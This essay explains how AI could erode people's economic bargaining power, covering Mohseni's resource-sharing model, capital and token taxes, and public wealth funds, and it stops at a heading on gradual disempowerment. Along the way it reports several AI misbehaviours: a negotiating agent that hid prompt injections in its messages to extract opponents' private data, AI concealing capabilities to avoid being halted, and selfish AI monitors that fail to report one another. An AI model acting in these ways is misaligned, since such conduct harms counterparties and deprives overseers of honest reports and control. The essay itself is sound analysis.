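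An agent also has to learn what its owner wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees chatted with Claude for about five minutes and then sent agents to trade books for them. The agents' rankings of pairs of books matched their owners' 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about their owners, not because they traded badly.

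Agents can also make expensive mistakes. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Automated but Risky Game* that some AI buyers exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price. Buyers with large budgets also gave in sooner, despite instructions to get the lowest price. Newer models still make some basic errors. Nine models tested on 6,156 simulated Christmas shopping trips bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, although Claude Opus never did (Manic, 2026, *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*).

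The other side may attack an agent directly. MIT Sloan describes a competition between AI negotiators in which one of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection: it hid instructions in its messages to make opponents reveal private information. This is closer to spying than to persuasion, so a rule-abiding AI would not do it, but anyone who hires an agent still has to guard against opponents that would.

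Even a perfect agent can do little for a person with a bad fallback. In the table's last row, the teacher would get only 10 even if her agent won the entire surplus, because the firm can earn 90 without her.

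## What happens to people's bargaining power once AI no longer needs them?

People would lose most of their bargaining power once AI no longer needed them, because the AI would not be worse off if they refused to cooperate. The teacher in the earlier example was close to this position when the firm could earn 90 without her and 100 with her. Mohseni applies similar reasoning to everyone, using a model in which humanity and AI divide the world's resources. In it, people stay as well off as they were before AI only if it still needs them, they can cause it large losses, or it cares about them.

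### How Mohseni's model works

The model treats land, energy, materials and all other resources as a total of 1. People's share includes whatever AI pays them and whatever it leaves to them. Their welfare depends on that share and on how much they can get out of each unit of resources:

Welfare = 1 − e^(−productivity × share)

Before AI, people had all the resources and their productivity was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63, which is their no-interaction baseline. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need only a 0.2 share to be as well off as before, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

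| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Share people need | The share that makes people as well off as before AI | 0.2 |
| AI's independence | The fraction of its full output that AI could produce without people | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| People's loss | The fraction of their earlier welfare that people lose if there is no deal | 50% |
| AI's loss | The fraction of its full output that people can cost the AI if there is no deal | 0 |
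| AI's care for people | The weight the AI gives to people's welfare instead of its own goal, from 0 to 1 | 0 at first |
| AI's capability | The AI's output per unit of resources | 100 |

Mohseni makes no claim about what AI systems feel, so "care" only describes how they behave. An AI with no care for people gives up resources only when it gains at least as much output by doing so. If its independence is 0.7, people's cooperation accounts for 30% of its output, and it will give them a share of at most 0.3. Trade alone can therefore keep people as well off as before only if:

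Share people need < 1 − AI's independence

In the example, this holds while independence is below 0.8. The AI's capability does not change this threshold, because greater capability raises what the AI gains from working with people and what it can produce alone by the same proportion.

Comparative advantage does not remove this limit. It implies that people can add something to production, so independence is below 1, but people need it to be below 0.8.

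### How a peaceful deal can leave people worse off

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement point, which is what they would have without a deal. If AI has made that worse than their life before AI, they may accept a deal that also leaves them worse off than before.

The next table applies Mohseni's formulas to the example, with both sides equally good at bargaining.

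| AI's independence | Most the AI would give | Share people get | People's welfare compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 132% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 111% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 56% |
| 1 | 0 | No deal | 50% |

When independence is 0.7, both sides prefer the deal to no deal, and nobody uses force. People are still 8% worse off than if AI had never existed, but they accept because they would otherwise lose 50%. In this example, people become worse off than they would be without AI once independence passes about 0.63, although deals that both sides prefer to no deal remain possible until 0.8.

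An AI that was much better at bargaining could do this sooner. If it had nearly all the bargaining power, it could hold people close to 50% even while it depended on them completely. Mohseni also tested 16,384 combinations of values. In 62% of them, a deal could benefit both sides even if the AI didn't care about people, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not forecasts.

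People have a second source of leverage if they can impose losses on AI when talks fail. These losses add to the share people can demand, so an AI loss of 0.1 would raise the limit on independence from 0.8 to 0.9. But this leverage shrinks as AI's output grows. If a government can cost AI firms $10 billion by cutting off power to data centres, the loss is 10% of their output when they produce $100 billion a year, but 0.1% when they produce $10 trillion.

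### Will AI become independent?

Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent of people as it becomes more capable, rather than deriving this from the model. To become fully independent, AI would need to do all the work people do, and robots would need to build and maintain everything that computing requires, from mines to power stations. The AI managers in Stockholm and San Francisco still needed people to make the coffee and serve customers. New kinds of work for people might also keep appearing, in which case AI might never become fully independent.

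Unequal partnerships in biology can last, as the one between cells and the mitochondria that supply their energy has. Mohseni argues that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had been doing. People could keep their place by becoming something like a domesticated species, but those who hope for a partnership with AI want to avoid that outcome.

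AI can also stop needing people for some kinds of work while still needing them for others. An AI that needs no accountants may still need electricians, so people could have leverage as a group long after most individuals had lost theirs.

### Why competing suppliers lose their leverage

Even people whose work AI needs may have no bargaining power if others can do the same work. Suppose an AI-run firm needs technicians to repair its machines, and two towns can supply them. The repairs are worth $10 million a year to the firm. Each town earned $3 million a year before AI but would now earn only $1 million without the contract. If one town asks for $5 million, the other can ask for $4.9 million and win. They will keep undercutting each other until the price is about $1 million. The winning town then earns about a third of its former income, even though the firm cannot operate without technicians.

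The towns could avoid this by bargaining together, as workers do in a union. Competition between AI firms would also help, since several firms bidding for one town's technicians could push the price up to $10 million. But at most, these measures get people the full value of their work to AI. If robots could do the repairs just as cheaply, that value would be zero, however many firms were bidding.

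Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something AI cannot get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. In one of Mohseni's calculations, the 5% of the population that controls the computing supply stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI does not care about them at all. The other 95% need the AI's care for them to be at least 0.81 when its independence is only 0.5. But Mohseni assumed that the 95% have less bargaining power and more to lose from a failed deal. If they matched the 5% on both, they would need no care at an independence of 0.5. The calculation shows only how large the gap could be.

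Treating humanity as one party makes most people's position look better than it is, because people could be richer on average than before AI even if most of them were poorer.

### How much would AI need to care about people?

An AI that is fully independent and has nothing to fear from people will leave them enough only if it cares about them. In the example, giving people a share of 0.2 costs the AI 0.2 × 100 = 20 units of output and raises human welfare from zero to 0.632. The minimum care is:

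20 ÷ (20 + 0.632) ≈ 0.97

However the gains are divided, the AI would have to value a unit of human welfare at least about 32 times as much as a unit of its own output. If the AI had all the bargaining power, it would need to put slightly more weight on human welfare, about 0.98.

The figure of 0.97 depends on the units in which Mohseni measures the AI's output. In units ten times as large, the same AI's capability would be 10 instead of 100, and the minimum care would be 0.76. In any units, the minimum rises towards 1 as capability grows and everything else stays the same. At a capability of 10,000 in the original units, it would be 0.9997.

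This trend depends on the AI's goals being insatiable, meaning that as AI gets more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it compared with what people would gain from that unit. The goal of doing as much computing as possible could be insatiable in this sense, but the goal of running one hospital well would not be, because the AI would run out of uses for more land and energy.

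When Mohseni assumed that the value of the AI's goal does not grow with capability, the typical minimum care fell from 0.98 to 0.51 in cases where independence, people's potential losses and the AI's bargaining power were all high. Nobody knows which kind of goals future AI systems will have, but developers may be able to influence this through training.

### Could growth make people cheap to support?

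Optimists reply that a much richer economy could support everyone with a tiny fraction of its resources. If AI made resources 500 times as productive in human hands, rather than five times, people would need only 0.2% of them. At an AI capability of 100, the minimum degree to which the AI must care about people for them to have enough would drop from 0.97 to 0.24, so even a mildly benevolent AI might leave them enough.

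Mohseni accepts that growth makes people cheap to support but points out that an AI with no care for them still has no reason to do so, since it would give up something and gain nothing by providing even a share of 0.002. For an AI that does care, the result depends on whether the economy or the AI's capability grows faster. If its capability also rose a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, the minimum care needed would return to 0.97.

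People also need land, food and energy, and Mohseni argues that technology can reduce these needs only up to a point. Growth is therefore much more reassuring if AI cares somewhat about people than if it doesn't care at all.

### Would an independent AI leave people alone?

Matthew Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that as people became less important, harming them would become easier, but AI would have less reason to do it. He compares people in that position with today's hunter-gatherers, who have so little power that they rarely get in the way of anyone else's plans.

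Barnett considers the objection that AI might treat people as people treat wild animals, which lose their habitat to roads and farms even though nobody wants to hurt them. He gives three reasons to expect better. Unlike wild animals, people can negotiate agreements. AI systems may want rules that protect weaker parties, since newer systems will eventually overtake them too. People may also be able to enhance their own abilities. He supports giving AI systems legal rights so that they can pursue their goals through trade instead of conflict.

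In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies that people would have less and less to offer and that AI systems could extort ever more from them. Law-abiding AI would not extort people, but they could still have less and less to offer in lawful trade. Barnett answers that even with extortion, people would probably be better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much extra wealth. Mohseni's model shows that extra wealth does not guarantee this. AI can greatly increase total wealth while lowering people's disagreement point (what they would get without a deal), and people may receive none of the gains.

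Mohseni agrees with Barnett that if AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything people use, people would keep what they had before AI even if talks failed and the partnership ended. They disagree about whether AI will want the same resources as people. Hunter-gatherers posed little threat to farmers and ranchers, but many lost their land, often by force, because the newcomers wanted to use it.

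### How AI could outbid people without violence

The outbidding that Smith and Barnett both fear is enough to worsen people's disagreement point.

Suppose a household pays $1,500 a year for 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, at $0.15 each. An AI company can earn $0.60 from each kilowatt-hour after paying its other costs. If power stations cannot expand quickly, the company's bids might push the price up to $0.50. The household would then have to pay $5,000 for the same electricity, or cut its use to 3,000 kilowatt-hours to keep its bill at $1,500.

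The AI company has bought electricity from a willing seller at the market price. The household has no contract with the company, so it cannot bring that price down by refusing to deal with the company. If the household later asks the company for work, its position without a deal will already be worse than it was before AI. In the model, that worse position is enough for people's loss to be above zero.

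Property protects people more than Mohseni's main calculations indicate. In those calculations, AI loses nothing when talks fail, as if it could then use every resource. But a rule-abiding AI could not take what people own and refuse to sell. If people own 30% of all resources, a fully independent AI has only the other 70%, which is an AI loss of 0.3 in the model. This exceeds the 0.2 people need for a good deal, so one is possible again. People could, for example, trade 5% of all resources for technology that makes the rest of theirs five times as productive. With a share of 0.25, they would be about 13% better off than before AI.

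They might not get such terms. Without a deal or the new technology, their 30% share would provide only 41% of their earlier welfare, and a very tough bargainer could keep them close to that level. Their leverage would also shrink if they had to sell property to pay for food and power. If they sold 2% of what they still owned each year, their share would fall from 30% to below 20% in 21 years.

People might also struggle to enforce their rights. Kulveit and colleagues describe a 2018 paper in which the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider whether competition from AI could make necessities unaffordable and leave people too weak to preserve their property rights. An AI that obeys the law would respect those rights, but people could still lose them if lawmakers changed the law.

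### Why less generous AI systems could spread

Even if some AI systems care about people, competition could favour those that do not. Suppose a generous AI leaves people 20% of its resources and reinvests the other 80%, while a selfish one reinvests everything. The selfish one grows faster, so AIs like it gradually make up more of the AI population.

Penalties can prevent this. In Mohseni's model, a penalty is any loss a selfish AI suffers for its behaviour, including when customers leave or its developer retires it. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fraction of resources lost.

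| Chance of detection | Resources lost if detected | Expected penalty | Selfish AI keeps | Generous AI keeps | Which spreads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 15% | 85% | 80% | Selfish |
| 80% | 30% | 24% | 76% | 80% | Generous |

So selfish AI spreads unless the expected penalty is at least as large as the share that generous AI leaves to people. Penalties are also less reliable if AI systems monitor one another and selfish ones do not report each other. In the second row, generous systems would win only while selfish ones made up less than about 17% of the population, because beyond that there would be too few honest monitors. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the group they monitor.

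*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows how helpful AI could spread even though helping people slows its growth. Copies of the same AI share software and hardware, so one failure can hit all of them at once. If people mainly repair the systems that have helped them, helping people works like insurance against such failures. Suppose helping uses 5% of an AI's resources and a shared failure occurs in 2% of AI generations, where a generation is one cycle of training and use. If AI cannot repair itself and people always identify the helpful systems correctly, the fastest-growing type of AI helps people 40% of the time.

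This protection also depends on AI needing people. With the same numbers, helpfulness disappears once AI's own capacity to recover reaches about 41% of what people can provide. The protection weakens, too, when people repair the wrong systems. If they repair helpful systems 90% of the time and selfish ones 10% of the time, the 40% falls to 28%.

People may also stop checking which systems are helpful. Checking takes time and money, but everyone shares the benefits, so each person does better by leaving it to others. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who do the checking eventually die out if they get no extra benefit from it. This is another problem with treating humanity as one party, because people can lose leverage they could have kept by acting together.

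In the model, if AI depends completely on people to recover from failures, it cannot drive the human population to zero, because a shrinking human population would make fewer repairs and the AI population would shrink too. But the human population could still go through periods of severe decline.

### Securing commitments while people still have leverage

People's leverage may be temporary, so they have reason to use it early. Suppose people and AI each get 100 under the current arrangement. More advanced AI would raise the total from 200 to 1,000, but people expect to get only 50 of that because the AI would need them less. If people can still halt development, they will, and both sides miss out on the larger total. If AI or its owners could make a binding promise to give people 150, both sides would gain from continuing.

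The promise is hard to enforce because the party bound by it will be much stronger by the time it has to keep it. Mohseni argues that people should set up ways to enforce such promises while they can still halt development, because later they would have to bargain for enforcement from a weaker position. Lo and Zhao use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that people should set up accurate ways to reward helpful AI while they can still shape how it evolves.

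A moderately caring AI might not solve the problem. In one of Mohseni's examples, if the AI doesn't care about people at all (a care level of 0), then in 65% of cases they halt development even though both sides could have gained from continuing. At a care level of 0.8, this rises to 86%. A more caring AI gives people a better deal at the start, so they have more to lose by continuing. These halts disappear only when the care level is very close to 1.

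People also need to know when they are losing their leverage. Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI still depends on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it is. If governments halted every AI above a certain level of ability, even a well-meaning system would have a reason to hide what it could do. A rule-abiding AI would not deliberately fail a test, but governments would struggle to tell which systems were rule-abiding.

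Laws could make promises binding, but Mohseni asks who would enforce those laws once people had lost their leverage. If another AI did, people would depend on how much it cared about them. If the law worked through limits built into the AI, developers would have to make those limits reliable, which is a form of the alignment problem that the law was supposed to avoid. For the same reason, receiving property now is safer than being promised it later. The property would still need protection, but people would not have to rely on a much stronger party to hand it over.

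## Could people live on capital, taxes and public funds instead of wages?

People could live without wages if they owned enough capital, or if governments paid them out of taxes or a public fund. Capital means shares, machines, land and other property that brings in an income. Many pensioners already live on it. But most people own too little to live on, and even for those who own plenty, their share of the economy could shrink.

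### Hanson's proposal

Robin Hanson argues for relying on property in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He compares living alongside far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they look for low prices, people they like and protection from theft, and care little how the locals would answer a survey about their values. Similarly, he says, people should want robots that respect property, whatever else the robots want. People could then live on "retirement income" from what they own, which Hanson expects to buy a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

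The proposal depends on robots using the same law with each other as with people. A robot that undermined property law to take a person's house would then put its own property at risk.

Hanson's plan works only for people who own enough before their wages fall. At a 5% return, someone who spends $30,000 a year needs $600,000 in capital. Most Americans are far from owning that much, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. About a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1% of households hold 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half hold 1%.

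Poorer households that have wealth keep much of it in their homes. A home saves its owner rent, but Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little value from automation, because it wouldn't be useful to robot factories. Land might gain more, but it makes up little of the price of most houses. The price of the median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

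### Growing richer while owning a smaller share

The human-run firm in the earlier example fell far behind a more profitable AI-run rival even though its capital kept growing. People who earn the same return as others but save less can also fall behind. Suppose two groups each own half of an economy's capital and earn 10% a year on it. The first group spends a tenth of its income, so its capital grows by 9% a year. The second spends half, so its capital grows by 5%.

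| Years | First group's capital | Second group's capital | Second group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 25 | 8.6 | 3.4 | 28% |
| 50 | 74 | 11 | 13% |
| 100 | 5,529 | 132 | 2% |

After 50 years, the second group is about 11 times richer, but it owns only 13% of the total.

Whether the second group has lost anything depends on what it wants to buy. It can afford far more factory-made goods than it could at the start. But total capital has grown 43-fold, and if land prices have risen as much, the group can buy only about 27% as much land. Hanson makes a similar point in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, where the scarce good is property with a sea view, and rich neighbours would be less of a problem if they preferred mountains.

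A smaller share also gives its owners less control. A group whose share of a company's votes falls from half to 13% usually loses the power to block a proposal.

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, argues in *AI and the Human Condition* (2026) that people judge their lives by comparison with others, so great inequality would bother them even if they had everything they needed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Dos Capital* (2026) that he would happily accept a thousand times as much wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. But he worries that very rich owners would turn their money into political power, which could put everyone else's comfort at risk.

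### Which investors end up with the wealth?

Patience and accurate forecasting both help investors keep their share of wealth. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among equally patient investors who choose how much to save, those who predict accurately end up richest and drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to investors who differ in patience.

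In a second paper, *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley combine the two qualities in a single number:

Survival index = log(discount factor) − divergence of beliefs from the truth

The discount factor measures patience. A person with a factor of 0.95 values satisfaction next year at 95% of the same satisfaction now. The divergence is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the true probability times log(true probability ÷ believed probability), and it is zero when beliefs are correct.

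For example, suppose a certain industry has a good year half the time. An investor who thinks the chance is 60% has a divergence of:

0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.4) = 0.020

| Investor | Discount factor | Believed chance of a good year | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but impatient | 0.95 | 50% | −0.051 |
| Patient but mistaken | 0.99 | 60% | −0.030 |
| Patient and accurate | 0.99 | 50% | −0.010 |

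Any investor whose index is below the highest eventually loses almost everything, so only the patient and accurate investor survives here. If that investor left the market, the mistaken investor would outlast the impatient one, because enough patience can make up for bad forecasts.

The losers fall behind without anyone cheating them, because the impatient investor sells claims on future income to spend more now and the mistaken investor keeps betting too much on good years. In the simplest version of the model, if the first and third investors start out equally rich, the impatient one holds about 11% of their combined wealth after 50 years. People have good reasons to be impatient, since they need to eat and will eventually die, but an AI-run fund instructed to maximise long-run growth would have neither reason.

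The result needs two conditions that real economies may not meet. First, markets must be complete, meaning that investors can trade a claim to money in each possible future. Real markets are far from complete. Second, the economy's total resources must stay within a fixed limit or grow slowly enough. Blume and Easley warn that the result may fail if resources grow too quickly, and many people expect AI to cause such growth. A fixed total also makes losing much worse, because an investor whose share falls to almost nothing has almost nothing to live on, whereas the slower group in the earlier example could keep getting richer.

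When markets are incomplete, investors with accurate forecasts can lose out to investors with inaccurate ones. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a case in which overoptimistic investors push up the price of an asset. Accurate investors see that it will now earn little, so they sensibly save less and spend more, and they can end up with nothing while the optimists survive. People could therefore fall behind AI investors without making a mistake. But an incomplete market can also protect people from their own impatience. For example, someone who can't sell their state pension in advance will still receive it in old age.

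### Trammell and Patel's case for a global capital tax

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued that the rich save more and earn higher returns than the poor, so inequality keeps growing until a war, a tax or a wasteful heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because capital used to need workers. A delivery firm with ten drivers gains a lot from its tenth van and very little from its twentieth. As investors buy more vans, the return on each falls and firms compete harder for drivers, so some of the gains go to wages.

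Self-driving vans would end this correction, because the twentieth van would be as useful as the tenth. If AI and robots could do all work, nearly all income would go to owners of capital. Trammell and Patel estimate that if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at around 0.95 on the Gini scale, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person gets everything. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

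But they expect people to save at different rates and earn different returns, so inequality would keep rising. The fastest-growing AI companies are often private, and ordinary savers can't easily buy their shares. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

How people invest also affects their share of wealth. With equal saving and equal opportunities, nearly all wealth would eventually go to those who roughly follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. On a bet that wins 60% of the time and pays even money, the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth each time. Someone who always staked half would eventually lose almost everything despite the favourable odds, while someone who never bet would keep their money but fall behind those who followed the rule.

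Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global and steeply progressive tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be global because owners can move their investments abroad far more easily than workers can move. They imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. At a 5% return, it takes nearly a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country. At a 100% return, which might be possible with robots that build robots, it takes less than a year.

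Robot factories could also operate in places with few people, including international waters. A country that attracted enough of them might outgrow the rest of the world and become too powerful to punish. Trammell and Patel therefore think a global tax would become both more necessary and harder to agree on.

Thompson doubts there would be a problem. If robots could do everything, he argues, everyone could have everything. He also expects people to keep inventing new jobs and wanting things from other people. Farming employed 81% of American workers in 1810 and employs about 1% now, and most of today's jobs did not exist then. His first argument holds only if somebody gives the robots' output to people who cannot pay for it. As Coles and Hammond showed, people can starve even when there is enough food for everyone. In a rich economy, even a small tax could prevent that, but a government would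 have to impose it.

### Would a capital tax hurt workers?

Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that workers would end up paying a capital tax. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax, a 20% tax on returns means an investment must earn 5% before tax, so nobody will fund a machine that earns 4.5%. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so they produce less and earn less. Owners could still save less even if a global agreement stopped them from moving their capital.

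In a standard growth model where capital receives 40% of income, a 20% tax on capital income eventually lowers wages by about 14% if savers demand the same return after tax. The tax raises less money than workers lose in wages, so they would be slightly worse off even if they received all the revenue.

However, people who have neither jobs nor capital would gain from the payments. Existing machines do not disappear when a tax starts, so their owners would bear much of the cost in the early years. And if wages had nearly vanished, the tax could not reduce them much further. Mowshowitz complains that Albrecht analyses how firms substitute capital for labour in a world where AI has already replaced labour. Albrecht doubts that workers' share would ever reach zero and is mainly concerned with the decades before it could. His objection is therefore strongest during the transition, when many people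 would still depend on wages.

Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth but think it would still be worthwhile. In a January 2026 addition to the essay, they discuss a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally. This would not discourage saving, because people would pay the same rate whenever they spent their money. But wealth would still become concentrated among those who saved the most. Mowshowitz adds that AI does not consume in the ordinary sense, so taxes like this would fall on people rather than AI, and people would lose their share of the economy even faster.

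### Could AI end up owning the capital?

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Trammell and Patel assume people will remain the owners. If the law lets AI own property, the AI systems that set out to earn the highest returns will gradually accumulate more of it than people do.

In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge explains how people who own capital could lose power peacefully. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of Europe's capital and controlled its politics. They were in an ideal position to pay for the factories and railways, but within 100 to 200 years they had lost most of their power, in some countries without violence.

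Millidge gives several reasons why the same could happen to people. New technology creates new kinds of capital, and owners of farmland did not automatically become owners of steel mills. Investors can't buy a share of everything, because the fastest growth often happens in new firms that need little outside money. They also struggle to judge what an unfamiliar business is worth, so its founders keep some of the gains. Managers know more about a company than its shareholders do, and the gap would be much wider if the managers were AI.

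Finally, Millidge argues that these losses would compound, so existing owners' share would keep falling even if they lost only 1% of new value to AI. How fast it fell would depend heavily on the percentage lost. The table assumes that people own everything at first and that the economy doubles ten times, to about 1,000 times its original size.

| Share of gains on people's capital that goes to AI | People's share after ten doublings | People's wealth compared with the start |
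|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

A 1% leak is almost harmless for a very long time. But Millidge thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half of new value, so the essay's prediction is closer to the last row, where people are much richer but own very little of the economy. Millidge thinks living standards would probably rise for a while, as they eventually did for many descendants of aristocrats. In the long run, people's survival would depend on whether AI wanted the same resources.

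One reader pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this average includes only families that kept their estates, and that revolutions and land reforms ruined many more.

Another reader objected, more fundamentally, that the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were working for themselves. If developers could build AI that reliably worked for its owners, the gains would stay with people, just as the aristocrats would have kept the gains from industry if the industrialists had worked for them. Millidge's argument is therefore mainly about AI with goals of its own, and the essay's remedy is to prevent AI systems from supporting and copying themselves independently. But most people would still have to own some of the obedient AI to benefit from it.

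### Who would pay for public support?

People without capital would need governments to raise the money, and each way of doing so has different payers and different escape routes.

| Source of money | Who pays | How they could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly tax on capital | Owners at first, then workers too if investment falls | Investing abroad or saving less |
| One-time transfer of company shares | Existing shareholders | Starting the next company abroad |
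| Tax on AI use | AI companies or their customers | Running AI privately |
| Tax on land and natural resources | Their owners | Almost impossible |
| Tax on consumption | Everyone who spends | Spending abroad |

Natural resources are attractive to tax because owners can't move them to avoid paying. But according to Trammell and Patel, natural resources earn no more than about 5% of all income, so even a 100% tax could provide people with at most about 5% of the average income. This would do little to reduce inequality, but it might still be enough to live on. If average income rose to 20 times today's level, 5% of it would equal today's average.

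### Public funds in Alaska and Norway

Public funds can give everyone a claim on capital without requiring them to save. Alaska's voters set up the Permanent Fund in 1976, and the state pays at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into it. The fund held about $80 billion in 2024, or more than $100,000 per resident. It has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, but the dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. The state spends most of the money it withdraws on public services.

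Norway's fund is much larger. At the end of 2024 it held about $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for every Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, or roughly $9,000 per person. The money goes into the national budget rather than to individuals.

The Norwegian fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. A country with no AI companies could likewise buy a stake in foreign ones, but it would have to pay the market price. Norway could afford this because oil companies pay 78% tax on their profits from Norwegian oil and gas. They accept that rate because they cannot take the oil elsewhere, whereas an AI company can build its next data centre in another country.

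### The proposed American AI fund

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill to create a similar fund from shares in AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that it would pay dividends to the public and help pay for housing and other needs. According to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), the companies would make a one-time transfer of half their equity, and a seven-person commission would oversee the fund. The government would also get voting rights and seats on company boards.

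Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, values the fund at $7 trillion, or about $20,000 per American. If it paid out 3% a year, as Norway's fund does, each person would get about $600 a year. Paying each person $15,000 a year would require a fund about 24 times as large. AI companies could become that valuable only if they took over a very large part of the economy. The fund would therefore pay the most when people most needed it, so it is more useful as insurance than as a source of income today.

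Existing shareholders would bear the cost, including employees and pension funds. Moving abroad later would not get their shares back, but new investors might fear a second transfer. If they thought there was a 10% chance of losing another half, they would expect to lose 5% of their investment on average, and some would put their money elsewhere.

The non-partisan Congressional Research Service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, IANS reports. It also noted that President Trump had discussed government stakes with AI companies, but no details were public as of July. The bill was still a proposal in late August 2026.

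Some AI companies may welcome a public stake. Cameron notes that OpenAI and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have published ideas for economic policy. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that such companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. A government that owned $7 trillion of AI shares would lose $700 billion if a new safety rule cut their value by 10%, so it might hesitate to pass the rule.

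### Taxing tokens and compute

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for research on a tax on AI use. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies often charge by the token. A 10% token tax would add $0.10 to each dollar of billed use. Each country would collect the tax from customers located there, so countries without AI companies would also benefit.

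A tax on tokens would give AI companies a reason to underreport them, so Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the numbers. If these checks failed, companies would pay a standard rate for their type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's internal workings. The first two methods still need research. Companies that run open models on their own computers could avoid the tax entirely, unless governments tracked the chips.

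The tax might also miss much of the work that AI takes over. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a company that replaced its own accountants with AI would pay nothing. Where the tax did apply, it might raise very little. The earlier tax preparer charged $300 per client, and the AI firm that replaced her spent $5 on computing. A 10% tax on that $5 would raise $0.50. If she had paid 15% of her fee in tax, the government would have received $45, and a token tax would have to be 900% to raise as much.

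Governments could instead tax compute, which may be easier to check. But if engineers found a way to do the same work with half the compute, the tax on that work would halve. A token tax that charged a fixed amount per token would not change in this case, but one that took a percentage of the bill would shrink whenever AI became cheaper.

Foreign governments could also retaliate. Several European countries already tax the revenue of large digital companies, many of them American, and the United States has threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, since the European Union's large market helped it pass privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

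### Cash or capital?

Governments could give people regular cash payments or a lump sum of capital to invest. Under a 2025 law, the United States government already puts $1,000 into an investment account for each eligible child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 7% return, this would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. Trammell and Patel propose a much larger program that would tax big inheritances to top up small ones, possibly with a "baby bonus" for every child. They cite research suggesting that about half of inherited wealth is money people had saved in case they lived longer, so taxing it should reduce saving by less than other capital taxes would. Mowshowitz replies that very advanced medicine might leave few inheritances to tax.

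People can keep capital and pass it on, but they can also run out of it. If someone with no wages receives $200,000, earns 5% a year on it and spends $15,000 a year, the money lasts about 22 years. In today's economy, that person could look for work and start saving again. If AI had taken the jobs, they and their children might never recover, so Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how quickly people spend their capital.

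Nobody can spend their share of Alaska's fund in advance, but politicians can reduce the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half during a budget crisis, and the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the cut the following year.

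## Would losing economic weight cost people political control?

Losing economic weight would probably make it harder for people to control their governments, but it would not automatically end democracy. The best evidence comes from oil-rich countries. Governments that are funded by oil instead of taxes tend to stay autocratic, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This matters to anyone who hopes to live on public payments, because a government could stop making them.

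### The gradual disempowerment argument

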